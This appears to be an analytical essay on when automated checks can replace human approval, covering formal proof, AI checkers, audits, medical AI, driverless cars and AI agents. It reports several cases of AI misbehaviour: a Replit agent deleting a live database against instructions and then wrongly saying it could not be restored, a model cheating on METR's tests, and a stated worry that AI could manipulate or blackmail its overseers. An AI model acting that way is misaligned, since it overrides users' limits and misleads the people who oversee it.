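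Impressive performance on hard tasks can't replace this kind of testing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. In November 2025 it estimated this "50 percent time horizon" at 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates fell to 27 and 32 minutes respectively, so the model that seemed much more capable was no more reliable.

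Even an 80 percent success rate would be disastrous for medical denials. METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99 percent success gives tasks of about seven seconds, though METR makes no such claim and the curve is probably a poor guide so far from its middle. Models have also improved greatly since 2025. But a buyer who hears that a model can do five-hour tasks still knows almost nothing about how often it fails at tasks that take five minutes.

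### Formal proof

Tests cover only the cases somebody tried, while a mathematical proof covers every case its statement describes. A person or an AI system writes a formal proof in a language precise enough for a computer to check each step against fixed rules of logic. The checking program is small enough for experts to inspect thoroughly. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, however long it is.

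The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows why mathematicians wanted such a program. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes it as a long mathematical text and three major pieces of computer code. Twelve referees worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but couldn't certify all of it and had run out of energy. Their difficulties delayed publication of the full proof until 2006, as *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) recounts.

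The referees had the authority to certify the proof but had not finished checking it. Hales had meanwhile started a project in 2003 to write out the whole argument in formal languages, and his team completed the check by computer in 2014. A computer can now recheck the main statement in about five hours, although some of the inequalities it depends on took thousands of hours of computing time.

The Kepler project took more than a decade, but AI systems now formalise proofs much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a result the company announced in September 2026. By November, Anthropic said the same work took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood, and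 found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. For mathematical proofs, these results already cast doubt on Catalini and colleagues' assumption that verification will stay tied to human time.

Much AI-generated mathematics is still published without a formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a widely used formal language. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one argument and two papers that relied on it. It also revised 14 others.

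The mathematician Alex Townsend thought OpenAI should have released the formally verified manuscripts first, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI had formalised everything in a smaller August release, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Another mathematician, Andrew Sutherland, expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable and worries mainly about the majority that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

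Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but it cannot detect that the definition describes the wrong thing. Even when a Lean proof is complete, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for OpenAI's results.

A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it is meant to translate. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad argument for the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT produced a different proof with the correct factors, and Lean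 accepted it. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 for a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one case, the written proof claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so it proves less. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The main theorem therefore probably holds, but a mathematician who uses the written bound in her own work would be relying on a claim that no machine has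 checked.

The same paper argues that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This rules out a program that is guaranteed to translate every text correctly. People or AI systems may still translate a particular paper well, and Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work.

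In *Regulating AGI*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposes extending formal proof from mathematics to the actions of AI systems. He thinks human approval of each action is too slow, and that powerful AI systems could manipulate, bribe or blackmail the people responsible for it. Instead, people would write the rules, and software would allow an action only after proving that it obeyed them. He acknowledges that stating each field's rules formally would take enormous effort, though he expects AI to help.

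Some of the insurer's rules would be easy to state formally, such as "no denial goes out without a physician's recorded approval". Others would be very hard, such as "no patient loses care that she needs", because nobody has a formal definition of need. Even the easy rule can be formalized incorrectly. The programmers might write it as "every denial marked *medical* has a physician's approval" and prove that the software always obeys it. If the software marks the stroke patient's denial *administrative* because three more weeks would exceed a standard limit, the letter goes out without a physician's approval and the proof still holds. Someone who knows how the insurer works has to read the formal rule and notice what it leaves out.

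### AI checkers

An AI checker can follow ordinary written instructions, so it doesn't need a formal definition of medical need. The insurer could give a second AI system these instructions, the stroke patient's denial and her record, and ask whether the record supports the denial. The checker might find the therapist's note on page 31. But it can also miss the note or report a problem that doesn't exist, as the Linux kernel's review bot sometimes does, so its approval shows only that it found no error.

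One way to catch errors that a checker misses is to add a second checker. How much this helps depends on how strongly their misses are correlated. If each checker misses 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. But some errors are hard for both checkers, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

Let *m* be the share of errors that each checker misses, and *b* the share that both miss. Score each checker 1 when it misses an error and 0 when it doesn't. The covariance of the two scores is *b* − *m*², and each score has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*). The correlation, *r*, is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

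*b* = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, *b* is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent.

| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's missed errors that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.2 | 2.8 percent | 28 percent |
| 0.5 | 5.5 percent | 55 percent |
| 0.8 | 8.2 percent | 82 percent |
| 1 | 10 percent | 100 percent |

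Suppose an insurer's software makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and two automated checkers each miss 10 percent of those mistakes. If the checkers' misses are independent, 2 mistakes would get past both, compared with 11 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more checkers may hardly help. Suppose the correlation arises because all checkers give the same verdict on half of the mistakes and judge the rest independently. At least 5 percent of the mistakes would then get past every checker, however many the insurer bought.

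Engineers learned long ago not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program to the same specification, then ran every program on a million inputs. On 1,255 of the inputs, more than one program failed, far more than independent failures would explain, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

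AI models seem to have the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models used as judges favoured answers from models that resembled them.

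The correlation *r* in the formula describes whether two checkers miss the same errors. The 60 percent figure measures something else, and it comes from exam questions rather than from checking somebody else's work. So there is good evidence against assuming independence, but the insurer can't look up the right value of *r* for its own checkers. It could measure *r* by planting known errors and counting how many each checker misses and how many both miss.

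The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives some idea of how a human compares. Calculated from the reported counts, the correlation between the physicians' errors and the AI system's rose from about 0.15 before the physicians saw the system's answers to about 0.49 afterwards. A second check needs to make different errors from the system, and the physicians lost much of that advantage once they had seen its answers. These figures pool all the physicians' answers, so they are only a rough guide.

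An insurer can make an AI checker less likely to repeat the original system's errors by giving it different evidence or a different task. If both systems read the same half-page summary, neither can find a note that the summary left out, so their correlation on this kind of error is close to 1 even if different companies built them. A checker that reads the full record might find the note. It can also help to give the checker a different task, such as listing every statement about the patient's mobility before it learns what the first system recommended. Different evidence probably matters more here than a model from a different company.

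A precise question also helps. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof worried them and why, and it found the mismatch with the Lean code in less than four minutes, even though OpenAI had built both ChatGPT and the model behind the proof. An insurer with 10,000 decisions doesn't know where to direct such a question.

The insurer must also decide what happens when only one checker flags a denial. If one flag is enough to stop the denial, the pair misses 5.5 percent of errors at a correlation of 0.5, but every false alarm from either checker goes to a physician. If both must flag it, physicians see fewer false alarms, but the pair misses 14.5 percent of errors. The better choice depends on how much worse a wrongful denial is than ten minutes of a physician's time, which no checker can settle.

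A checker also becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting the original software until the checker stops flagging errors. They remove the errors that the checker can detect and leave those that it can't, so the rate of flagged errors falls towards zero, which looks like success. To find out whether the software has improved, the insurer needs a checker, or a person, that the developers haven't been trying to satisfy.

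### Third-party audit and certification

An insurer that tests its own software and chooses its own AI checkers has a motive to choose lenient ones. An outside auditor is supposed to remove that motive. She usually examines both the software and how the organisation manages it. At the insurer, she might ask who approved the latest update, which tests they ran first and what happened to patients' complaints. If the answers meet her criteria, she issues a report or a certificate.

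Audits of this kind are a form of system approval, and they can miss bad decisions in a well-organised company. The auditor might confirm that the insurer tests every update without noticing that the test cases contain no records longer than 20 pages. She could also reread some denials, but the rule of three applies to her sample too. If she reads 100 and finds no errors, as many as 3 percent of all denials could still be wrong, or 300 in 10,000.

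In 2026, several American governments moved to use or study independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or approves to assess AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot that may approve up to five of them and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest AI developers to hire one. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

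California's version, SB 813, became law, although the same article states that it failed. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, dated 9 September, the day the governor signed it. The law is much weaker than the version AI Frontiers describes, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text of a California law that requires a state agency to set criteria for designating verification organisations. The agency considers whether they have the technical expertise to assess an AI system's risks and are independent of the companies they assess. No company has to hire one. If somebody sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Some of the experiments on medical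 AI suggest that a certificate may reassure patients, but the agency must state publicly that its criteria don't amount to an endorsement of any AI system.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the same company within the past 12 months. They must keep their records for at least ten years. Every report must describe the audit's limitations and include a signed and dated statement of compliance, which adds another human signature for the system rather than for each decision.

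On 18 September the governor ordered the agency to deliver its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 instead of 2028. He also asked for recommendations on placing verifiers inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would create its own rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

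Payment is the most obvious weakness of these schemes. Under SB 813, a verification organisation may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. The company therefore can't pay for a pass, but it can hire a more lenient verifier the next year, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers argues that any scheme in which developers choose and pay their verifiers has this flaw, and would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it.

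An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the worry. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the reform changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. A government could still adopt the whole reform, but California has not done so.

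An AI auditor also has a harder job than a pollution inspector, who has an instrument, a legal limit, and measurements that a colleague can repeat. Nobody has yet agreed how many wrongful denials a good insurance system may produce or how to count them, so two honest auditors could examine the same software and reach opposite conclusions.

### What a check tests and what people wanted

An honest and independent auditor can also be misled by measuring the wrong thing. The specification gap is the difference between what a check tests and what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call output that satisfies the measure but violates the intention behind it "counterfeit utility". Software offers the clearest examples, because programmers have relied on automated tests for decades and can examine the ones that go wrong.

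SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. A model solves a problem if its code passes the accompanying tests. The set is called "Verified" because in 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the problems for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description didn't include. At least 16 percent of the set was therefore faulty, even though humans had approved every problem.

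Code can also pass its tests without being ready to use. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers read the code that had passed and judged none of it ready to use, because of problems such as poor documentation and missing tests. Newer models write much better code, but tests still check only for the things their authors chose to include.

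A model may even cheat on the test used to assess it. METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly with how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. Counting those attempts as failures is defensible because the model didn't do the task. Not counting them as failures is also defensible, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly and its ability could otherwise be understated. More attempts would make either estimate more precise without showing which one to use. That depends on what the estimate is for, which somebody has to decide. An employer who wants to know whether she can rely on the model should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what the model could do if misused might not.

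The insurer's specification gap could be much harder to see. Suppose it tests new software by how often the software agrees with past decisions, which is easy because it already has thousands of them. If the physicians who signed those denials had read only summaries, software that repeats their mistakes would get a perfect score and beat a more careful system that finds the therapist's note. The insurer could learn more by following a random sample of denied patients for three months and counting how many fell or returned to hospital. It would also need a comparison, since some patients fall even with the best care, and a person would have to decide how many more falls would make it wrong to keep denying care.

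## Where automated checks have replaced human approval, and where they have not

Even if an insurer counted falls among the patients it denied, it would still have to decide whether a physician should keep signing the denials. Laboratories, eye clinics, taxi companies and tennis tournaments have faced similar choices, and several no longer ask a person to approve each decision. We can compare them by asking what the person approved, what evidence replaced that approval, who is liable for mistakes, where uncertain cases go, and how people affected by a decision can object.

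### Laboratory results and medical images

Hospital laboratories stopped doing much of their case-by-case approval long before recent advances in AI. A technologist used to look at each blood result before a doctor could see it. With autoverification, software releases the result if it passes a list of rules. The analyser must have reported no fault, the value must be physically plausible, and it must not differ too much from the patient's last one. Results that fail a rule go to a technologist.

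Krasowski and colleagues (2014) described 13 years of autoverification, in which software checks results and releases them without human review, at one academic hospital's chemistry laboratory. The share of results released this way rose from 40 to 99.5 percent. The rules caught some very rare faults, such as a sample with more measured albumin than total protein, which is impossible because albumin is a protein. The laboratory is responsible for its results whether software or a person releases them. A doctor who knows the patient still sees the result before acting on it and can order the test again if it doesn't fit the patient.

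In 2025 the NHS in England had to arrange new blood tests for at least 55,000 people because analysers at some hospitals had given inaccurate readings on a diabetes test. Doctors had wrongly told some of these people that they had diabetes. Each reading looked plausible, so a technologist reviewing them one at a time would probably have approved them too. A laboratory is more likely to notice such a fault if it checks whether the average of thousands of results has changed.

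Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to diagnose it without a doctor reading the images. A technician can operate such a tool. Bracic and colleagues point out that this matters to patients who may have difficulty getting to an eye specialist. The trial behind the authorisation included about 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. The software detected about 87 percent of the patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others.

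Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. The software would refer 87 of them to an eye doctor, along with about 90 patients whose disease is mild or absent. It would miss the other 13 with more than mild disease and recommend that they come back in a year. If the images are too poor to read, the software gives no diagnosis and the patient needs another examination.

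A person therefore examines every patient the software flags and none that it clears. A person also checks the insurer's denials of care, but nobody checks the eye clinic software's decisions not to send patients to a specialist. The clinic's arrangement is easier to defend because patients return every year and many would otherwise have no examination. In a trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered the software at their usual clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor.

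The company behind IDx-DR has said that it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Few developers of medical AI have gone so far. Patients also seem to want a regulator involved. In a 2023 survey reported in Carmona Clavijo's *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, 67 percent of 982 Americans considered FDA approval of a retinopathy tool fairly or very important. However, the question described a doctor using the tool, so it doesn't show whether approval would be enough without a doctor. Use has grown slowly. Wu and colleagues (2023) found only about 15,000 American insurance claims for these tools by the middle of that year, though their data didn't cover every patient.

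The NHS has taken a similar step with skin cancer. At some English hospitals, staff photograph a suspicious mole through a magnifying lens, and DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses the image. DERM received European certification in 2025 to do this without a doctor. In the same year NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, recommended using it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve the number of urgent referrals dermatologists have to see, and asked for better evidence on black and brown skin.

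Skin Analytics has reported that about 99.8 percent of the lesions DERM clears are not melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer. That figure is high partly because most referred lesions are harmless. If 3 in 100 were melanomas, a program that cleared every lesion without examining any would be right 97 percent of the time. At 99.8 percent, a hospital that discharged 5,000 people a year on DERM's assessment would send about ten home with a melanoma. Dermatologists miss melanomas too, so to judge DERM, the hospital would need to know how many they would have missed among the same patients.

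The hospital can't easily find out whether a lesion it dismissed was cancerous. Surgeons remove suspicious lesions and a laboratory examines them, but nobody tests the ones the hospital dismisses. A patient whose mole keeps growing can ask her general practitioner for another referral. If the delay harmed her, she would normally claim against the hospital, but this remedy depends on her noticing a problem after the hospital has told her the mole is harmless.

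### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a Utah pilot in which AI renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement". But Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

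The system, from the company Doctronic, verifies the patient's identity and earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) set out three phases in which doctors first approve each renewal, then review each one soon after it goes out, and finally check a random sample.

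Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewing 720, and the reviewing doctors wanted more information in about 65 of those. It referred the other 280 to a doctor, and doctors considered about 87 of those referrals overcautious. Before the pilot, Doctronic had told regulators that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases, Becker's Hospital Review reports. In the pilot, doctors agreed with 91 percent of its recommendations to renew. Only the lower figure measures how the system handles renewals.

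The state's summary also gives a higher figure of 97 percent, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. The second doctor saw only cases where the first wanted more information, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The doctors who reported these results also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

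Agreement between a doctor and a machine is also weak evidence about harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months in, notes that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and rates the disagreements as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

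Utah has set stricter numerical targets for another company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of Legion's first 250 recommendations before the company can move to review after the fact. They must then agree with more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 before it can move to monthly samples. Doctronic's early results would have failed the first test. Legion could pass that test with four disagreements and still have a true disagreement rate of nearly 4 percent. A dangerous reaction that affects one patient in 5,000 would probably not appear.

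The state has since tightened the rule for Doctronic to leave the first phase. The company originally needed 250 renewals in total but now needs 250 within each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms.

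A doctor's name will stay on each prescription even if no doctor looks at it. Every renewal goes out under the licence of a physician who has approved either the renewal itself or the protocol the system follows. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or show that they can pay claims themselves, and they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves all of patients' legal remedies and allows the state to end the pilot at any time.

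According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors. In the later phases, the named physician would also answer for prescriptions she never saw. Unless she could change the protocol or stop the system, she would be a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over.

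Patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and a pharmacist can refer a doubtful renewal to a doctor. Both routes work best when the patient or pharmacist can see the mistake. A patient who forgot to mention a new heart problem may be happy with her two-minute renewal and see no reason to ask for a human.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical decision. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The state refused but set up a working group with the board. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

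Another Utah pilot may remove prior approval sooner. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's app has prescribed eight acne creams and gels to patients who may never have used them. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they go out, and then spot-check at least a tenth every month. One hundred patients is a very small test, but the worst likely result is red, peeling skin, which usually improves when the patient stops the treatment. This time the company met the licensing board beforehand, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

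### Driverless taxis

A taxi driver makes thousands of small decisions an hour, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Regulators instead license the driverless taxi company, and its software makes the driving decisions. By early 2026, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel.

The evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes mainly from crashes. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Because there were few such crashes, the plausible range was wide, from 39 to 99 percent. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but companies have to report these crashes to the federal government, which makes them hard to hide. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles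 without a death to show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, far more than the study covered.

When a Waymo car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote employee for guidance. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars met dark traffic lights at the same time and sent more requests than staff could answer quickly. Cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo's software could usually handle a dark junction, and the company said its cars had crossed thousands of them that day. But referring uncertain cases to people works only if the cases don't all arrive at once. An insurer that sends every unusual record to one physician could have the same problem.

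Software faults also repeat across a fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The district recorded more violations after Waymo said that an update would fix the problem. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the child had minor injuries. But once a company finds the right fix, it can correct every car at once.

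Pedestrians, unlike passengers, don't choose to be involved with a driverless car. If one injures them, they can at least claim against a company that California requires to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. They don't have to show that a particular programmer was careless to find someone who can pay. For a long time the police had no driver to ticket, but a California law now lets them send the company a notice of the violation.

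A regulator can quickly halt the replacement of human drivers, as California did with Cruise, Waymo's main competitor. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise had driverless cars, a rich parent company and millions of miles of experience, but it had lost the trust of the people who had approved its system. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

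A business partner can also bring people back. Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas in spring 2025 but returned human observers to the cab two weeks later at the request of one of its manufacturers, according to *AI Can Make Decisions Better Than People Do* (Mims, 2025). The software still did all the driving. Aurora had also tested it in simulations of every fatal crash over five years on the motorway between Dallas and Houston, and its chief executive said the software would have avoided them all. Those results evidently weren't enough for the manufacturer, and simulations of past crashes couldn't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

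### Line calls and strike calls

Tennis has replaced human approval with automated checks about as completely as any field. Cameras track the ball, software calculates where it landed, and a recorded voice calls "out". In 2025, Wimbledon removed its line judges and the men's tour adopted electronic calls at its tournaments. The French Open, played on clay where the ball leaves a mark, kept its line judges.

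Wimbledon still has a chair umpire, who had to step in during a match in July 2025 after an operator mistakenly switched off the ball-tracking system on part of Centre Court. A ball from Sonay Kartal landed long and nobody called it. The umpire stopped the point and ordered a replay, which denied Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova a point she should have won and, soon afterwards, the game. She still won the match. The club apologised and changed the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking by hand.

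Tennis players used to challenge a line judge's call and have the cameras check it. Now the cameras make the call, and players usually cannot appeal it. At a clay tournament in Madrid in 2025, Alexander Zverev was so sure of an error that he photographed the ball's mark with his phone, and the umpire gave him a warning for unsportsmanlike conduct. Most players appear to accept the lack of an appeal because the same system judges both sides and a wrong call loses a player one point. The lack of an appeal would be much harder to defend if the call decided whether somebody went to jail.

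Baseball has so far stopped at an earlier stage. Umpires in Major League Baseball still call each pitch a ball or a strike, but since the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask a camera system to check the call. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge if it succeeds. In a trial during spring training in 2025, players won about 52 percent of their challenges. Players challenge only the calls they think are mistaken, so this figure doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong overall.

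In baseball's challenge system, an umpire makes the call and a machine can overrule it, which reverses the usual order of human and machine. Players choose which calls to challenge, and a limit on failed challenges discourages them from challenging everything. The minor leagues also tried having the machine call every pitch, but many players and coaches preferred challenges. Tennis used a challenge system for years before it dropped its line judges, so baseball may also move to full automation, only more slowly.

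Challenging a decision also requires knowing what happened. This is easier for a batter, who watches the pitch from a few feet away, than for the stroke patient, who sees only a letter.

### Where a person still signs

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (together, the AAA-ICDR) have built an AI system that could decide some disputes, but they leave the final award to a human. The system launched in November 2025 and handles construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. It summarises each side's case, lets the parties correct the summary, and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

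Mims reports that professional arbitrators, judges and law students had found the system reliable in tests, but a month after its launch nobody had used it in a real case. Bridget Mary McCormack, who heads the association, blamed the system's novelty. Both parties must agree at the start to use it. A party that expects to win on the law might welcome a predictable arbitrator, but its opponent then has a good reason to refuse. Courts also rarely overturn an arbitrator's award merely because it is wrong, so the parties have little protection against a mistake. With a human signature, the award remains an ordinary one that courts know how to enforce, and the parties can hold someone responsible for having read the draft.

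Airliners still have human pilots even though autopilots fly most of a long journey. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot rest away from the cockpit during the cruise while the other flies alone. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A pilot flying alone might fall ill or asleep, and nobody would notice her mistakes. The agency has since turned to cockpit technology that could help pilots with these problems.

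The second pilot checks a colleague as well as a machine, so a more accurate autopilot wouldn't fully replace her. The regulators also asked for evidence of equal safety, which is hard to produce when accidents are so rare. They accept automation more readily if the alternative is a crash. In December 2025 an emergency system made by Garmin landed a small aircraft in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure, its first landing in a real emergency. The two pilots were conscious but chose to leave the system in control.

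Scientific journals let researchers use AI but refuse to list it as an author. Leading publishers and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors ruled this out after several papers named ChatGPT as an author in late 2022 and early 2023. An author has to take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest and answer questions about it later. If a result turns out to be false, for example, the journal needs someone who can find the original data or admit that they never existed. These reasons would hold even if an AI system wrote the whole paper without mistakes, so the journals' position is less likely than most to change as AI improves.

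Organisers who want AI authors have had to create their own venues. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required each paper's main author to be an AI system and also used AI reviewers. It received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. Even there, humans still had to take responsibility for the papers and answer questions about them.

### Approval of AI agents' actions

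An AI agent takes many steps an hour that might need approval, such as reading a file, changing a program, sending an email or deleting a folder. A person who had to approve each one would get little benefit from delegating the job. The companies that build agents therefore try to teach them which steps need a person's approval.

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should avoid unnecessary delays on long tasks, for example by making choices that people can easily reverse. It should be especially cautious before a destructive action, because that is when waiting for a person is most likely to be worthwhile. If another AI agent passes on a human's approval, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and should check it against other information if the action is harmful or irrevocable. An agent that lacks the authority to approve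 something doesn't gain it by relaying an approval.

In its corresponding document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. The scope can cover how much the model may spend, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. Models should also tell the user about side effects that would be hard to reverse. Both companies thus want approval to depend on an action's consequences, much as Utah lets software prescribe acne cream but not opioids.

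However, an AI agent can ignore a written instruction to ask for approval. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything without his permission. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company started to separate test databases from live ones. An agent that has no access to the live database can't delete it, even if it fails to ask for permission.

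People also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

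This looks like a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Experienced users may have learned where the agent goes wrong and now focus their attention there. They may also have grown complacent, and a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. The analysis compares people with different amounts of experience, so some of the difference may be due to people who dislike supervising an agent having stopped using it early.

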